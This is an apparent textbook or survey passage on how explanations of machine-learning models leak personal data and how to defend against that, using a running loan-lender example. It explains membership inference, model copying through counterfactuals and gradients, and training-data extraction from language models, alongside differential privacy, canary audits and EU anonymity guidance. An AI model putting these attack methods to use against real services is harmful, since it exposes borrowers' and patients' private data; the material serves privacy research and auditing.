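An attacker who has obtained the weights of the lender's model from one gradient could work out the averages from the Shapley values in a single letter about their own application. The attacker could then calculate any applicant's income, debt and time in the job from that person's letter, without querying the lender again.

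An attacker who has a copy of a more complex model can also run it millions of times without paying the lender or alerting it, and can calculate gradients from it even if the lender returns only "approved" or "refused". Explanations calculated from the copy can then help the attacker choose which queries to send to the real service.

A copy of a model isn't always a good substitute for the original in attacks on the training data. Membership inference relies on small differences between a model's outputs for its training records and for other records. A copy trained only on the model's answers to other inputs may reproduce its decisions without those differences, so high agreement between the two doesn't show that the copy leaks as much about past borrowers. An exact copy of a decision tree's decisions would keep any branch that applied to only one borrower, but even it might lack the probabilities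 that some attacks need.

### Personal data in written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning may state a person's features directly, whereas working them out from Shapley values takes some calculation. Suppose the lender gives a model the applicant's bank statements and asks it to reason before recommending a decision. The reasoning might mention monthly payments to an addiction clinic, while the final letter says only that the applicant's debt is too high. Anyone who can read the reasoning, such as a member of staff or an outside firm that stores the lender's records, would then learn about the payments even though the letter did not mention them.

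Written reasoning can also contain information that the applicant never supplied. A model might infer from someone's purchases that they are pregnant, and write this down while considering whether their income will fall. The inference may be wrong, but it could still harm the applicant if an employer or relative saw it. If the lender supplies earlier applications for comparison, the reasoning about one applicant could also repeat another applicant's details.

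Stated reasoning can disclose private information even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its recommendation. If the clinic payments had no effect on the recommendation, mentioning them would disclose the applicant's treatment without helping to explain the decision.

There is much less evidence on how often such disclosures occur than there is on feature scores. Oksuz and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026, and all 25 in their review attacked models that used tables, images, graphs or sensor readings. They say that few studies cover text and language-model systems. Their review included only membership inference, inversion and extraction, so it would have excluded a study that only counted the personal details in a model's reasoning. Its results therefore cannot show that written reasoning is safe, or how dangerous it is.

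The closest result comes from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions revealed traits of users. The autoencoders are a separate tool, so their descriptions don't show how often a model's own reasoning would disclose the same traits.

The methods for testing numerical explanations don't transfer easily to text, because an average error makes sense for an estimated income but not for a sentence about a clinic. A more suitable test would put invented private details into applications and count how many appear in the reasoning but not in the final answer, which would measure the marginal leakage from the reasoning. The test would miss details that the model inferred, so someone would also have to compare the reasoning with the documents that the model received.

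## Protecting explanations, and whether transparency and privacy must conflict

An organisation that gives explanations may need to protect its training records, the data of the person whose case is being explained, and the model. Most defences protect only one of these. For the training records, Oksuz and colleagues consider differentially private training the strongest general defence because it comes with a mathematical guarantee.

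### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the results of a calculation. The calculation has to involve chance, usually because someone adds random noise to it. Let A be the calculation, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

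Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, one record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 1 at most 2.72 times. The number δ, such as 0.00001, is a small allowance for results that break this limit.

Suppose the lender wants to publish the average debt of 1,000 customers, none of whom owes more than 50,000 euros. Adding or removing one customer moves the average by at most about 50 euros. A standard method for δ = 0 adds random noise with a typical size of 50/ε euros. At ε = 1, the published average would be wrong by about 50 euros, which hardly matters. With only ten customers, one person could move the average by 5,000 euros, and the noise would have to be 100 times larger.

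The definition also limits membership inference. Let S be the set of results that lead the attacker to answer "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of a result in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If the record was not in the data, it is the false-positive rate. Putting both into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This applies to every attack, however much computing power or background knowledge the attacker has. With δ = 0, the highest possible true-positive rates are:

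| ε | At a false-positive rate of 1% | At a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | No limit | No limit |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula's upper limit on the rate is above 100%. Attacks on a model trained with ε = 8 may still fail, but researchers have to test this experimentally.

### What post-processing covers

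Private training usually changes how the computer adjusts the model's parameters. At each step, the computer calculates how far each record would move the parameters, caps that movement, and adds random noise to the total. This limits how much any single borrower's record can affect the finished model.

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, point out that this protection extends to explanations of the model. They rely on post-processing, the general property that a calculation using only a private result, without going back to the data, is at least as private as that result. An explanation falls in S exactly when the model is one of those whose explanations fall in S, and the definition already limits the probability of getting one of those models. A lender that trained its model with ε = 1 could therefore answer any number of requests for explanations,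 or publish all the weights, and past borrowers would keep the same guarantee.

Post-processing does not cover the reference data. If the lender compares applicants with the average of its real customers, each explanation uses those customers' records directly. Patel and colleagues note that the reference data is often part of the training data, in which case a training record can affect the explanation without going through the private model. The same is true of influence functions and of counterfactuals chosen from real records.

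Private training also does not protect the explained record, because the applicant's income was never in the training data. Anyone who knows the lender's weights and averages can recover that income from the applicant's Shapley values just as easily after private training. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that reveals personal data without any calculation. A bank's model predicts that a customer, Carol, will not default because she is female, has paid on time for three months, and had a bill below $434.50 two months ago. Private training would protect the people whose records produced those rules, but the explanation would still disclose Carol's sex and payment history.

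Nor does differential privacy stop anyone from copying the model. The gradient of a privately trained linear model is still its list of weights.

### Protecting the reference data

The lender could protect its reference customers by adding noise to its averages once and using the same noisy averages in every letter. An error of 50 euros in the average debt would change the applicant's Shapley value for debt by 0.005. With only ten reference customers, the same protection would require more noise, and an error of 5,000 euros would change the value by 0.5, which is larger than the size of the value itself (−0.4). The lender would also need noisy averages for income and time in the job, and the privacy budgets for the three averages add up.

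Methods that reuse the reference records for each applicant need a more elaborate defence. Patel and colleagues designed one for explanations like LIME's. Their method fits a linear formula to the model's predictions on real records near the explained one. It adjusts the formula in steps, adding noise at each one, and weights the records so that no single record can have more than a small effect. They prove that, ignoring a slowly growing factor, the error is at most proportional to √n/(mε), where n is the number of features and m is the number of reference records. Halving ε therefore doubles the possible error unless the number of records also doubles.

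With plenty of data, the private explanations largely agreed with LIME's. On about 8.8 million film reviews, at ε = 0.1, the two shared an average of 3.9 of their five most influential words. On 1.5 million census records, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 to strengthen privacy made the average error about 22 times larger.

Those budgets each cover a single explanation. If the lender sent 1,000 letters at ε = 0.1 each, simple addition would give a total of 100. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still rises with every new letter. Patel and colleagues therefore reuse earlier explanations. If a new applicant is very similar to someone whose decision has already been explained, the service returns that explanation without using any more of the privacy budget. Otherwise it starts from a suitable earlier explanation and usually needs fewer noisy steps. In their tests, this approach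 used most of its budget on the first 100 or so requests. When the budget runs out, the service can still build new explanations from old ones, though with larger errors. The drawback is that later applicants may receive letters describing how the model treated someone similar.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Attackers do not always get explanations by asking for them. Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways to obtain one, and each calls for different defences:

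| How the attacker obtains the explanation | Defences | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it in reply to the attacker's query | Less detailed or noisier explanations, query limits | Attacks that need few queries |
| The attacker works it out from the service's predictions | Protecting the predictions too | Patterns that remain in the protected predictions |
| Someone shares, leaks or steals a report about another person | Encryption, access controls, deletion after a set time | Reports that people choose to share |
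| The attacker has inside access to the model or training data | Limits on what staff and auditors can see | Misuse by people who need that access |
| The organisation publishes a surrogate of the whole model | Privacy tests before publication | Attacks discovered after publication |

Private training limits what anyone without access to the training records can learn about past borrowers from the model by any of these methods. The other defences offer narrower protection.

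Query limits work best against attacks that need thousands of requests. They would hardly slow down someone copying the lender's formula, because three well-chosen counterfactuals are enough to reveal its decision boundary. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Aïvodji and colleagues warned that people who copy a model through counterfactuals can look like ordinary users and spread their requests over several accounts.

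Limits on queries also do not help when a thief takes an applicant's letter from an email account. The lender can encrypt its stored copies, let only a few employees open them, record who does, and delete them when it no longer needs them. These controls take nothing away from the explanation the applicant receives. They no longer help once the applicant posts the letter online, perhaps without realising that its scores reveal their income.

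A service that returns both predictions and explanations has to protect both. MemGuard, an earlier defence against membership inference, adds noise to the model's probabilities to mislead the attacker, but leaves the feature scores in the explanations unprotected. Liu and colleagues tested it against their explanation-guided attack, and Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack still scored a random member above a random non-member 87.2% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a service protected only the feature scores, attackers could still use the probabilities.

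### Noise, clipping and masking

Altering an explanation usually takes fewer resources than retraining the model. Ben Hmida and colleagues used three alterations in DeepLeak. Clipping limits how large a score can be, masking replaces small scores with zero, and the third alteration adds random noise.

In the lender's letter, the applicant's scores are −0.5 for income, −0.4 for debt and −0.6 for time in the job. Clipping at 0.5 changes the job score to −0.5, and masking scores with a magnitude below 0.45 changes the debt score to zero. With noise added, the three scores might become −0.42, 0.03 and −0.55. They no longer add up to the difference of −1.5 from the average customer, and the applicant would not learn that debt counted, although paying it down to 9,000 euros would have been enough to get the loan.

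Someone who knew the weights and averages would calculate an income of 31,600 euros, a debt of 7,700 euros and 2.25 years in the job. The true figures are 30,000, 12,000 and 2. The alterations hide the debt but leave good estimates of the other two features. A service that adopts them to prevent membership inference should therefore not assume that they also protect the person whom the explanation is about.

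DeepLeak applies these alterations to methods without settings of their own, such as plain gradients, and searches for safer settings for the others. LIME and SHAP, for example, can divide a picture into fewer, larger patches. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that, across 15 explanation methods, these changes reduced the success of their membership attack by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of no more than 3.3% in the explanations' utility.

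By "utility" they mean stability, or how little an explanation changes when the picture changes slightly. They also tried a measure of faithfulness but dropped it because its values varied too widely between methods. They tested 45 combinations of method and dataset, and 3.3% is the average loss for the eight in which stability got worse. The largest loss was 8.4%. In most of the others, stability improved, sometimes because of the added noise. Noise seems unlikely to make an explanation more informative, so these figures do not show that the altered explanations were still true to the model or useful to anyone.

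A large percentage reduction can also leave a serious leak. For Integrated Gradients on traffic signs, the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 43.5% to 15.9%, which is still about 159 times the rate from random guessing. DeepLeak offers no formal guarantee against other attacks. Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who does not adapt, but a real attacker could request several noisy explanations of the same record and average them.

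Adding simple noise to explanations may not prevent model copying either. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which altering the explanations changed the accuracy of a copied image model by at most 0.65 percentage points.

### Private counterfactuals

Noise does more obvious damage to a counterfactual, which has to be accurate to be useful. If noise raised the advised debt from 9,000 euros to 10,000, an applicant who followed the advice would score −0.1, and the lender would refuse again. If it lowered the figure to 8,000, the applicant would repay 1,000 euros more than necessary.

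Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into a counterfactual generator. Oksuz and colleagues report that attackers who used the private counterfactuals copied the model little better than attackers who had none, and that the counterfactuals kept some of their value as advice. Training the model itself with differential privacy avoids adding noise to each counterfactual, but Pawelczyk and colleagues observed that it can move the decision boundary and make the advice harder to act on.

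The lender could also round the debt limit down and tell the applicant that a debt of 8,000 euros or less would be enough. This is true and hides the exact boundary, but it would lead the applicant to repay up to 1,000 euros more than necessary, unless the letter made clear that a smaller reduction might also work.

### What private training costs

Private training avoids altering explanations one by one, but it can make the model less accurate. Patel and colleagues trained neural networks to classify film reviews and facial expressions at several privacy budgets, with these accuracies on test data:

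| ε | Film reviews | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| No private training | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 81% | 80% |
| 2 | 74% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 51% |

The reviews were either positive or negative, so 52% is little better than chance. At ε = 0.5, the explanations of the face model highlighted pixels apparently at random. They may have been faithful, since the model seemed to label faces almost at random, but they would not have been useful. At ε = 10, the models were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones, but the formula sets no limit on membership inference at a 1% false-positive rate.

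Later results were more encouraging. Huang and colleagues repeated their attacks on pretrained image models that they had adapted with private training. At privacy budgets (ε) from 0.5 to 8, the attacks did little better than guessing, and the models reportedly stayed accurate. The attacks still had slight success on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, and with two of the explanation methods at ε = 2. The privacy guarantee covered only the images used for adaptation, not people in the pretraining data. Huang and colleagues also left open whether the explanations were still good.

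In DeepLeak's comparison, differentially private training with ε between 8 and 10 reduced the models' utility by 2.5% to 10%, depending on the dataset. It completely stopped the attack on SHAP explanations for CIFAR-10. But the success rate of the attack on Anchors explanations fell only from 45.4% to 41.8% on CIFAR-10, and rose from 43.3% to 62.3% on CIFAR-100. These results are consistent with differential privacy, which doesn't limit the attack's success rate at these values of ε when the false-positive rate is 0.1%. The attack may also have worked partly by recognising the kind of picture, which private training does not hide.

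Allana and colleagues tested much stricter budgets, from 0.001 to 1, on random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on each prediction. Their version chooses the questions in each tree at random and uses the training data only to decide the answer at the end of each branch, so few calculations need noise. To explain a prediction, their method selects good trees that voted with the majority and merges the conditions the person met into one list.

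Membership attacks on the private forests did no better than guessing. But the attacks also failed on three of the four ordinary forests, so private training made a clear difference only on the student records. Those three forests may not have learned much. On the Adult census data, the ordinary forests were about 76% accurate, compared with 85% for Shokri and colleagues' neural networks. About three-quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be about as accurate as the forests. Private training lowered accuracy further at privacy budgets (ε) below 0.01, but by ε = 1 accuracy was close to that of the ordinary forests.

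Explanations changed even at the weaker privacy budgets. The features used in the private and ordinary forests' explanations overlapped by 0.88 to 1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 1,000 trees, but by only 0.39 to 0.87 with ten trees. The thresholds in the conditions also moved, so an explanation might still include a recent bill but give a different amount. Using more trees made explanations more consistent but also longer, and two lists that each include most features will overlap anyway.

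These results do not directly show that the explanations are safe, because Allana and colleagues attacked the models' predictions and relied on the post-processing guarantee to cover the explanations. Their method chooses trees partly by accuracy on the training set, and the guarantee does not cover this step because it uses the training records again. They could solve the problem by measuring accuracy on separate public data, which they already use for two of their other criteria.

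### Must a useful explanation leak?

Since all these defences have a cost or a gap, it is tempting to conclude that transparency and privacy must conflict. A general argument for this would be:

1. An explanation contains information about the model.
2. The model contains information about the people in its training data.
3. Therefore the explanation contains information about those people.

The conclusion does not follow, because the explanation may contain only information about the model that is unrelated to any particular person. In the earlier example with 1,000 past loans, removing one default raised the constant in the lender's formula by 0.0043 and left the weights unchanged, so the model contains a little information about that borrower. The applicant's Shapley values do not depend on the constant, so provided the reference averages stay the same, they reveal nothing about whether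 the borrower was in the data. They are still exactly true of the model and useful to the applicant. Post-processing guarantees that an explanation reveals no more about the training records than the model does, but the explanation can reveal less.

In practice the weights would move slightly too, and the lender could try to hide the change by rounding. Rounding usually works but gives no guarantee. A score of −0.2502 rounds to −0.3, but after an increase of 0.0043 it rounds to −0.2. An attacker who can submit invented applications could search for one whose score is that close to a rounding boundary. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its noise leaves no fixed boundary to find.

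Leaving out detail can deprive the reader of useful information. A letter that gave too little time in the job as the main reason would reveal less than three scores would, but the applicant would not learn that paying off some debt could also help. The loss is not always so great. Oksuz and colleagues found no rule that more detailed or more faithful explanations always leak more. Leakage depends on whether an explanation preserves the information that an attack needs, which may differ from what the reader needs. They cite a method by Zhong and colleagues that gives faithful logical explanations while revealing less about the decision boundary, although it does not protect the training records or the explained person.

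The premise that a model contains information about people is also ambiguous. The lender's model shows that debt makes repayment less likely, from which anyone can draw conclusions about a borrower, whether or not that borrower was in the training data. Membership inference works only if the model differs from the one the lender would have had without that borrower's data. A model that generalises perfectly would not depend on any one record, so its explanations could not reveal who was in the data.

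Real models only approach this. Huang and colleagues ran their strongest attack on gradient × input explanations of models without private training:

| Dataset | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data | Members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 96.1% | 9.3% |
| House numbers | 99.6% | 91.6% | 1.5% |
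| Food | 99.8% | 83.7% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.7% | 80.1% | 2.2% |

The traffic-sign model had almost no gap between training and test accuracy and leaked the least, but the attack still identified members at nine times the rate of guessing. The CIFAR-10 model had a much smaller gap than the CIFAR-100 model and leaked four times as much. A model that performs well on average may therefore still have memorised some of its training examples.

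Private training is more reliable because it limits the difference that the memorisation score measures. Suppose a model trained without one patient's record would recognise that patient's rare disease 5% of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding the record could raise this to at most 13.6%. Adding five similar patients' records could have a much larger effect at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 it could raise the rate to at most 8.2%. A strict privacy budget therefore prevents a model from learning about very small groups, whether their records contain errors or a real pattern that doctors would want it to learn.

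A lender's explanation of a decision can also put at risk the privacy of the person it is about, because it usually has to disclose some of their details. This harms their privacy only if somebody else reads the explanation, so the lender can reduce the risk by controlling who receives it, without making it vaguer.

Transparency conflicts with the privacy of training records when a decision depends on one person's data. Patel and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that labels everything +1 if a certain record was in its training data and −1 if it was not. Almost any useful output from that model reveals whether the record was there. A less extreme case is a decision tree with a branch that exists only because one unusual borrower defaulted. If that branch leads the lender to refuse a similar applicant, a full and faithful explanation would describe a rule that came from the borrower's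 record. The lender could give a vaguer reason, which would make the refusal harder to challenge, or give the full explanation and risk exposing the borrower. It could also remove the branch and accept that it might make more mistakes about unusual applicants.

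## Using explanations to find personal data held in a model

Explanations can also protect privacy, because a developer or auditor can use them to find out what a model has kept from its training data. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues called this goal privacy awareness and listed only one work under it, which also appears under two other goals. They listed 14 works under fairness and more than 100 under informativeness. Much of the later research concerns language models, which can store whole passages of text.

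### Memorisation, extraction and reliance

Suppose the lender fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) on past customers' files so that it can draft letters. One file contains the email address and phone number of a borrower, Anna Berg. The model has memorised the phone number if training on her file made it more likely to produce the number. Someone can extract the number if some prompt makes the model output it. The model relies on a sensitive feature, such as Berg's postal code, if changing that feature changes the output.

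Each of these can happen without the others. The lender's scoring formula relies on income for every applicant, but its four parameters do not contain anyone's income. The letter-writing model might produce Berg's email address only because everyone at her employer has an address of the form firstname.surname. Her phone number follows no such pattern, so the model could reliably produce it only if it had memorized it, and perhaps only in response to a prompt that no auditor tries.

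Extraction tests also assume different kinds of attacker. Researchers call a text discoverable if the model continues it correctly when given its real opening, and extractable if someone without the training data can construct a prompt that produces it (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*). The lender can test for discoverable text because it has the files, but a test for extractable text is closer to what an outsider could do.

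*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that neither memorisation nor extraction limits the other. In one construction, the model memorises a record that nobody can extract. In another, someone can extract a record in full, although no score based on the model's predictions for that record reveals this. The researchers reproduced the second case with a language model of more than a billion parameters, which passed standard audits but output a hidden text word for word after a single prompt. The second case requires a dishonest developer who controls the training, so it does not describe ordinary models, but it matters to an authority that has to rely on a developer's own tests.

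### What feature scores can show

Feature attribution is best suited to finding which inputs a model relies on. An auditor can check whether the postal code gets a large score, and for which applicants. If the lender never gave the model an applicant's sex, sex will have no score, even if time in the job acts as a proxy for it. To find the proxy, the auditor needs some records that list applicants' sex and must test whether the features with large scores predict it.

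Attribution can also hint at memorisation. A customer number should not help to predict repayment, so a large score for it suggests that the model has linked particular numbers to particular outcomes. A small score is less informative, as an experiment in *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers attached a made-up identifier to each clinical case in a set and trained language models to name the patient's diagnosis. When the prompt includes the case description, a model can work from the symptoms and ignore the identifier, so an attribution might give the identifier almost no weight. The researchers therefore removed the description and asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. A model could do reliably better than guessing only if it had memorised which patient had which diagnosis.

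### Comparing two halves of the data

To measure memorisation more generally, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the training data in half and train one model on each half. For each token of a record in the first half, they calculate

advantage = ln(probability from the model trained on the record) − ln(probability from the other model)

If the first model gives the next digit of Berg's phone number a probability of 0.60 and the other gives it 0.12, the advantage is ln(0.60/0.12), or about 1.6. For a stock phrase with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the advantage is only 0.02, because both models learned the phrase. Computing the advantage takes two models, whereas estimating memorisation directly takes many models trained with and without each record.

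In one test, the models had to give each job applicant's portal number, which was calculated from details in the applicant's file by a rule that the file did not state. The models learned easy rules and memorised almost nothing, but began to memorise the numbers when the rule was too hard to learn. Memorisation also kept growing after the models' performance on new data peaked, until they had trained for roughly ten times as long. Stopping training at the peak prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details. A few random numbers hardly affect average performance, so the average is a poor guide to when a model starts memorising them.

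The comparison can miss a person who appears in both halves, because both models may then contain the same phone number. Its results also come from models trained on half the data, so they may not apply to the model the lender releases.

### Scoring every training record

Influence functions start from one prediction, but a developer looking for personal data can ask how strongly each record shaped the model as a whole. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a score for this:

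GNQ = gᵀ·S⁻¹·g

Here g is the record's gradient, which describes how the record affects each parameter during a training step. S combines the gradients of the other records in that step, plus a small constant. A record gets a high score if its gradient points in a direction that few others share.

Suppose that only the constant in the lender's formula can change, and that a training step uses ten past borrowers with average features, one of whom defaulted. The default has a gradient of 0.77 and each repaid loan has one of −0.23. S is then roughly the sum of the squares of the other nine gradients, so the default scores about 1.2 and each repaid loan about 0.05. If five of the ten had defaulted, each default would score only 0.22, because four others would have the same gradient.

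Adding up a record's scores over the whole of training gives an upper limit on how much someone could learn from the finished model about whether the record was in the training data. A low total therefore suggests little risk of revealing membership, but a leak isn't certain when the total is high. The limit is approximate because its derivation treats gradients as roughly normally distributed. Calculating the scores added about 12% to the training time of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters.

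Abdelghafar and colleagues tested whether the scores predict extraction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd claims, such as one that spaghetti grows in underwater caves. They then gave the model the first 12 tokens of a sentence and counted a success if it completed the sentence exactly:

| How they chose the sentences | Extracted from the top 20 | From the top 40 | From the top 80 |
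|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient uniqueness | 20 | 35 | 64 |
| Comparing models trained with and without each sentence | 7 | 19 | 41 |

The attack extracted 5 sentences from one random sample of 20 and 9 from another. All of the top 20 sentences by gradient uniqueness were absurd claims, so the score may have been detecting absurdity, but that would not fully explain the result. The two random samples would have contained about 20 absurd claims in total, and the attack extracted 11 of them, so choosing absurd claims at random would have worked only about half the time.

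Gradient uniqueness gives low scores to common knowledge by design, because a model that has already learned a fact changes little when trained on it again. A politician's date of birth could therefore score low and still be easy to extract. A high score doesn't guarantee that extraction will succeed, either. In a second test, on news articles, the attack extracted nearly 90% of the second-highest-scoring group but only 70% of the highest. Abdelghafar and colleagues suggest that the attack was too weak to use all the available information. Alternatively, some of those articles may have left less information in the model than the upper limit allows.

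### Planting test records

A developer can also plant invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data and then try to recover them from the model. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested how much the results depend on the canaries. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic, and added 64 canaries, each with an invented name and a four-digit reference code. The model had to include the code in its answer.

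After training, they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely the model considered them. Exposure measures how high the right one came:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

The maximum is 13.29, when the right code comes first. A code in 5,000th place has an exposure of 1.

The median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions when the customer's message included the code during training, but reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when the message left it out. In the first case, the model had learned to copy the code from the message, and when the researchers put in a different code, it copied that one instead. As in the portal-number experiment, the model mainly stored what it could not copy or work out.

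A phone number that appears in both the customer's letter and the lender's reply may therefore be fairly safe, but one that staff added to the reply from another system may not be. An auditor who planted only numbers that appear in both texts would get a reassuring result that did not apply to the numbers staff added.

Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared in training. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), canaries repeated eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 near the start of training and 13.29 near the end. When the learning rate shrank during training, as it commonly does, the pattern reversed, with medians of 8.76 near the start and 1.32 near the end. The number of times other canaries were repeated also made a difference. Canaries repeated four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries had four repetitions, but reached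 the maximum when some of the others had more. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low risk of extraction in one set-up is not enough evidence of a low risk in another.

### Locating memorised text

If a model reproduces a training passage, its internal activity may show how. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier studied this in *Guess or Recall?* (2025), using three Pythia language models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They counted a 64-token passage as memorised if the model, given the first half, produced the second half exactly. They then trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages into categories using only the language model's attention maps. If two categories involve different mechanisms, their maps should differ.

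An earlier scheme by Prashanth and colleagues divided memorised passages into often-repeated texts, predictable patterns and everything else. With unmemorised passages as a fourth category, the lowest F1 score for any category was 64.7%. The best scheme that Dentan and colleagues found has three categories: passages the model has not memorised, passages it can largely predict from the first half, and passages it recalls. Its lowest score was 89.0%. Three categories are easier to tell apart than four, but the new scheme still scores much higher after a correction for chance, at about 84% against 53%.

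Guessing seemed to depend on the network's lower layers, and recall on connections between neighbouring tokens in the top layers. This could help the lender distinguish an email address the model worked out from a phone number it stored.

The evidence about layers is indirect. Dentan and colleagues used a variant of Guided Backprop, a method that failed the original randomisation tests of saliency maps, and they applied it to the image-recognition networks instead of the language model. They also cite better evidence from Menta and colleagues, who reduced word-for-word memorisation by switching off attention in the top layers, without losing the model's general performance. Neither study shows where a model holds a particular person's details. The method also starts from passages the researchers already know the model can reproduce, so it cannot find personal data that nobody has thought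 to look for.

### Audits that attack the model

An auditor can show that a model leaks personal data by attacking it, without explaining how it works. For example, the attack might produce Berg's phone number. Membership inference can also give a lower limit on the privacy budget ε. An attack with a true-positive rate of 5.13% at a false-positive rate of 1% is possible only if ε is at least ln 5.13, or about 1.6, ignoring δ and sampling error. This result would disprove a developer's claim that ε was 1. However, a failed attack does not set an upper limit on how much the model leaks.

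An auditor who fails to extract personal data from a model may simply have used the wrong attack. In their survey, Xiong and colleagues describe a prompt-based attack by Nasr and colleagues that made models reproduce up to 150 times as much training text as typical queries did. An audit that used only typical queries would have missed most of that text. Another study in the survey found that choosing the model's words partly at random, instead of always taking the most likely one, nearly doubled the leakage.

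Outside auditors cannot plant records or retrain the model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only some records known to be in the training data and some known not to be. However, the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to training. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, an attacker can tell them apart by vocabulary, and even a model that had learned nothing would appear to leak.

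The method therefore uses each record's content alone to estimate how likely it is to be a member, and counts only what the attack adds to that estimate. It produced usable lower limits for an image classifier and for GPT-2. The correction needs some overlap between members and non-members, so it would be little help if, for example, every member were a novel and every non-member a bank letter.

A developer could also combine explanations with attacks by scoring every record for gradient uniqueness during training, then trying to extract those with the highest scores. A high score does not show that anyone can extract the record. A successful attack does show this, but attacks are too slow to try on every record.

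### Why a clean explanation is not proof

An explanation of a prediction describes how the model treated one input. The lender could correctly explain a decision tree's decisions on 10,000 applicants without revealing a branch that applies to only one past borrower. A language model has far more possible inputs, and it might output Berg's phone number in response to only a few of them.

Explanations of the whole model can also miss personal data. A surrogate may leave out the branch. A list of a network's internal features may contain no borrower's name because the list is incomplete or because the network holds the name as a combination of several features. Researchers cannot yet fully explain a large model, so they cannot tell whether an explanation that shows no personal data covers everything the model holds.

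### Showing that a model is anonymous

A developer may want to prove that no personal data are present because EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous, and told national authorities to decide case by case. Some models cannot qualify at all, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For others, there are two conditions, which take account of all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

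- The likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a good average is not enough. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall, but membership was almost certain for some patients. Filtering the model's answers does not satisfy the first condition, because it doesn't stop someone who has the parameters.

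The EDPB wants documents that show how the developer chose and prepared the data, how it trained the model, and who tested the model, when and how. It also mentions measures of the likelihood of re-identification and the ratio of training data to parameters. For the lender's formula, with four parameters and thousands of loans, that ratio would be strong evidence. For a large network, the developer could use gradient uniqueness or the comparison between two halves to get a measure for each record, and planted records and attacks to get test results. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test.

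Feature attribution is less useful for finding personal data, because a model can rely on postal codes without revealing any individual's postal code. Methods for locating memorised text could show that a model inferred an answer instead of reproducing memorised text, but that may not help the developer much, because the EDPB also counts statistically inferred data as personal data, even if they are inaccurate.

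The EDPB treats differential privacy as a particularly important part of the training method. Differential privacy limits both extraction and membership inference, but the protection depends on how easy the secret is to guess. By the formula Che and colleagues use, training with ε = 1 and δ = 0 keeps the chance of extracting a random four-digit code below 0.03%, compared with 0.01% for guessing. For a yes-or-no fact that a guess gets right half the time, the limit is 82%.

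If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer's measures worked, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability. The authority may accept different levels of testing for a model that only employees can use and for one that anybody can download.

The standard is also changing, as the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would update the 2014 criteria that Opinion 28/2024 relies on. It was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data count as anonymous if no one can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person. Data that fail any of these three tests need further analysis.

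Under the draft, whether data is anonymous can depend on which organisation holds it. An independent research institute might have no realistic way of connecting the records it receives to anyone, while the hospital that sent them can still identify every patient. But if a company only processes data on the lender's behalf, the answer depends on whether the lender can identify people, so the lender could not make its model anonymous simply by paying another company to run it.

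## Deciding who receives which explanation

An organisation that has tested its model for personal data must also decide who may see which explanation of the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat this decision as part of responsible AI, by which they mean using AI in organisations with fairness, explainability and accountability at its core. They argue that organisations must consider explainability together with data privacy, model confidentiality, fairness and accountability, because an explanation cannot ensure the other four.

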